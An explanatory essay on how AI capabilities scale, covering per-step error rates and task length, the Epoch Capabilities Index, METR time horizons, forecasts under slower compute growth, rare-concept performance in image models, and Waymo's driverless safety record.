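If a model's error rate per step falls by a factor of ten, it can complete tasks ten times as long. Task length can therefore grow exponentially even if accuracy per step improves by less each year.

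The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% success within 15 turns.

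Accuracy dropped as the task went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes remained in their input. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of past turns, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. A reasoning version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, failed at four steps.

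### What a straight line on a capability index means

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Both trends are linear, although training compute grew about fivefold a year.

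The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, a website that charts the index, notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index. Epoch AI also changed the method in November 2026, so earlier and later scores may not be comparable.

A companion index for mathematics, described in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), uses the same two anchors and shows what a point can mean. It models the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

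probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Under this formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given question by a fixed factor. Suppose some number of points raises the odds tenfold. Moving up by that amount twice takes a model from 50% to 91% and then to 99%, so its failure rate falls from 50% to 9% and then to 1%.

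At high accuracy, a steady rise in points divides the failure rate by the same factor in each period. Exponential growth in compute would have the same effect if the failure rate followed a power law in compute. The same progress appears as a curve flattening towards 100% when plotted as accuracy, as Ord does, and as a straight line when plotted in points. The straight line doesn't show that returns to compute are poor, but it doesn't show that they are good either, because each further point takes more resources than the last.

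### Better methods or more compute

If compute alone had raised the index, each tenfold increase would have added about 9 points before reasoning models and 20 points after them. Compute in the largest training runs didn't start growing faster in 2024, so the steeper slope must come mostly from something else. OpenAI's own models illustrate this:

| Model | Release | Reasoning training | Index score |
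|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Yes | 162 |

GPT-5 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5, very likely with less training compute. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is cleaner because they share the same pre-trained network. R1, which had reasoning training, scored 140, while V3 scored 133. At the older rate of progress, that 7-point gain would have taken more than a year.

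Quantity still matters. Compute for reasoning training grew very quickly from a small base, and models began using much more compute per question. Epoch AI points out that these changes came within a few months of each other, so their effects can't be separated in the data. Some of the acceleration may also be temporary, because compute for reasoning training can't keep growing that fast.

The faster progress may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it in three of the four measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that give models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line, although only about a year of the data predates reasoning models.

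### How long a task models can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, then estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months. In a revision with more long tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

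*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

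The measured doubling time for the length of task that models can complete is about an eighth of what prediction error alone would suggest. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the excess loss, that length would double each time the excess loss halved, which takes 2.4 years at the present growth in training compute. Training on tasks, reasoning before answering, and tools that let models check their own work probably account for most of the difference.

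A horizon of one week at 50% success is still far from a week of dependable work. If failures came at a constant rate, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, though METR expects the trend to be similar.

### What the 2026 results show about hard functions

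According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and has helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored a record 170 on the index's mathematics component. Claude Fable 5.1 led on software with 167, three points ahead of Astra. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

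Models have also improved at games whose situations vary from one attempt to the next. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

A problem stated in 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, is one of about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible strings. A training set of 33 trillion tokens contains almost none of them, so mathematics and programming, like recognising objects in photographs, must have structure that models can learn. The results don't show which kind of structure is responsible, and they are weak evidence about fields where nobody can generate and check millions of practice problems.

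Results are weaker where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the capabilities index, met the standard expected of an employee.

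This gap exists partly because a model must meet every requirement of a task to complete it. A model that meets each of ten independent requirements 65% of the time meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. Hong and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to the benchmarks, which mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade and which developers sometimes train their models to pass.

### Ability if compute grows more slowly

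Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay longer time horizons. In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates, which is only possible in this model if F is a power law. The result is

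growth rate of Y = constant × growth rate of compute

so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods stay the same but the compute varies. A single slope fitted the families well over about four orders of magnitude, although the largest models did slightly worse than the line. They don't regard this as decisive because they tested only two families.

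They then used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years, because more of the remaining progress would have to happen after the slowdown.

Those dates already look too late. A working month is about four times as long as a working week, so a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would get there by mid-2027. The proportional rule can still give a rough idea of how much a slowdown would matter. The table assumes that the current doubling time goes with fourfold annual growth in a laboratory's compute, as at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025:

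| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from week-long to year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.6 months | 1.7 years |
| 2.5× | 5.4 months | 2.6 years |
| 1.8× | 8.5 months | 4.0 years |
| 1.5× | 12 months | 5.8 years |

Recent history gives reason to doubt the rule. The horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to between three and four without a matching rise in compute growth, so the "constant" changed when the training methods did, and it could change again in either direction.

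The model also assumes that experiments, not researchers' labour, limit research. If AI systems could speed up research without more compute, progress could be faster than forecast. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast would stop applying if software progress became self-reinforcing.

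### Rare concepts in image models

A model can score well on average and still do poorly on cases that appear rarely or never in its training data. These cases are the hardest remaining form of the curse of dimensionality.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse models perform on concepts that are rare in their training data. They compiled 4,029 concepts, such as animals, objects and activities, from 27 test collections, and counted how often each appeared in five training datasets. They counted an image only if both its caption and an image-tagging program indicated the concept. They then tested ten CLIP models, which match images with captions, and 24 image generators.

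Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency raised performance by the same amount. If that amount is 10 percentage points of accuracy, a concept that the model recognises 40% of the time after 1,000 images would need 100,000 images to reach 60% and 10 million to reach 80%. If the whole dataset grows 2.4-fold a year, every concept gets ten times as many images in 2.6 years. If it grows 3% a year, that takes 78 years.

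Frequent concepts might be easier, or their test images might look more like the training images. Udandarao and colleagues examined the second possibility by taking a set of 200 million training images and removing the 50 million most similar to the test images. The logarithmic trend remained, and it also appeared with an entirely synthetic training set.

Later work mostly agrees. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) trained CLIP-style models on 400 million captioned images and found roughly the same trend across 1,000 object classes, although some common classes did badly. When training sampled rare concepts more often, the model beat a standard one on rare classes after training on half as many samples, with almost no loss on common classes. *Mind the Tail* (2026) also reports better recognition when training data is selected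 to give rare concepts a larger share.

These two experiments changed the training data, so they show that frequency itself matters more convincingly than a correlation could. They also show that the trend doesn't fix the total amount of data needed, since developers can shift training towards the concepts that need it. But this only works if the dataset already contains enough different examples of the rare concept.

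For some rare concepts, it is hard to tell whether models do badly because the concept is rare or because it is difficult. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) finds that models are worse at recognising emotions with rarer names, such as contempt and helplessness, and that the pattern holds across languages. But contempt may also be harder to see in a face than joy, regardless of how often people write about it.

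Combinations are a further difficulty, because a model may have seen many cats and many lighthouses but never a cat in a lighthouse. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) separates the effect of seeing two concepts together from the effect of seeing each one often, by comparing how often the pair appears with how often it would by chance. The 4,029 concepts form about 8 million pairs and 11 trillion groups of four, and none of these datasets has anywhere near 11 trillion images. A model can handle most of these groups only by combining what it learned about each concept separately.

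The models that Udandarao and colleagues tested are now old and small, and the generators have at most 4.3 billion parameters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that players have to work out without instructions. That is a striking result on unfamiliar tasks, but the games are small, and a player can learn the rules by trying things out, which a model can't do when it is shown a single photograph of a rare bird.

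### Driverless cars

Marcus applied the argument about rare cases to driving. In an essay prompted by the work of Udandarao and colleagues, he wrote that there would always be outliers, and that this was "why driverless cars are still just demos". He also quoted Chomba Bupe, a technology entrepreneur from Zambia, who made a similar argument about data and scaling.

Driverless cars are now an ordinary commercial service in several American cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that by the end of June, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the pace at 50 million miles a quarter. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record,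 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, though nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger.

By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The studies count different kinds of crash, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

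*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that the crash rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

The evidence is weakest for deaths, the rarest outcome. About 100 people die on American roads each day, and Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over 271 million miles. That is too few to compare Waymo's death rate precisely with that of human drivers.

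Real driving also supplies examples of rare events slowly. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet meets a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles about twice a year, and one that occurs once in a billion miles about once every five years. Waymo accepts in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it can't find every unusual case on the road. It creates many of them in simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, and has driven tens of billions of simulated miles.

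Waymo also reduces what the networks have to learn from examples. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, directly captures the shape of the car's surroundings, and detailed maps show what is normally there. A separate system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

Marcus was right that collecting more examples doesn't cover every outlier, but wrong to infer that driverless cars would remain demonstrations. A car can be safer than human drivers without handling every outlier well, since people also meet situations they have never seen. The car can respond safely to many such situations by slowing down or stopping, so it doesn't need separate examples of each.

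Waymo's experience also partly supports Sutton's preference for general methods. The company replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, and says they benefit from the same scaling laws as language models. But it kept the maps, the extra sensors and the separate safety checks, and it still expands city by city. Its record shows that a company can make failures on rare cases uncommon in places it has prepared for, but not that a network can drive anywhere after seeing enough data.
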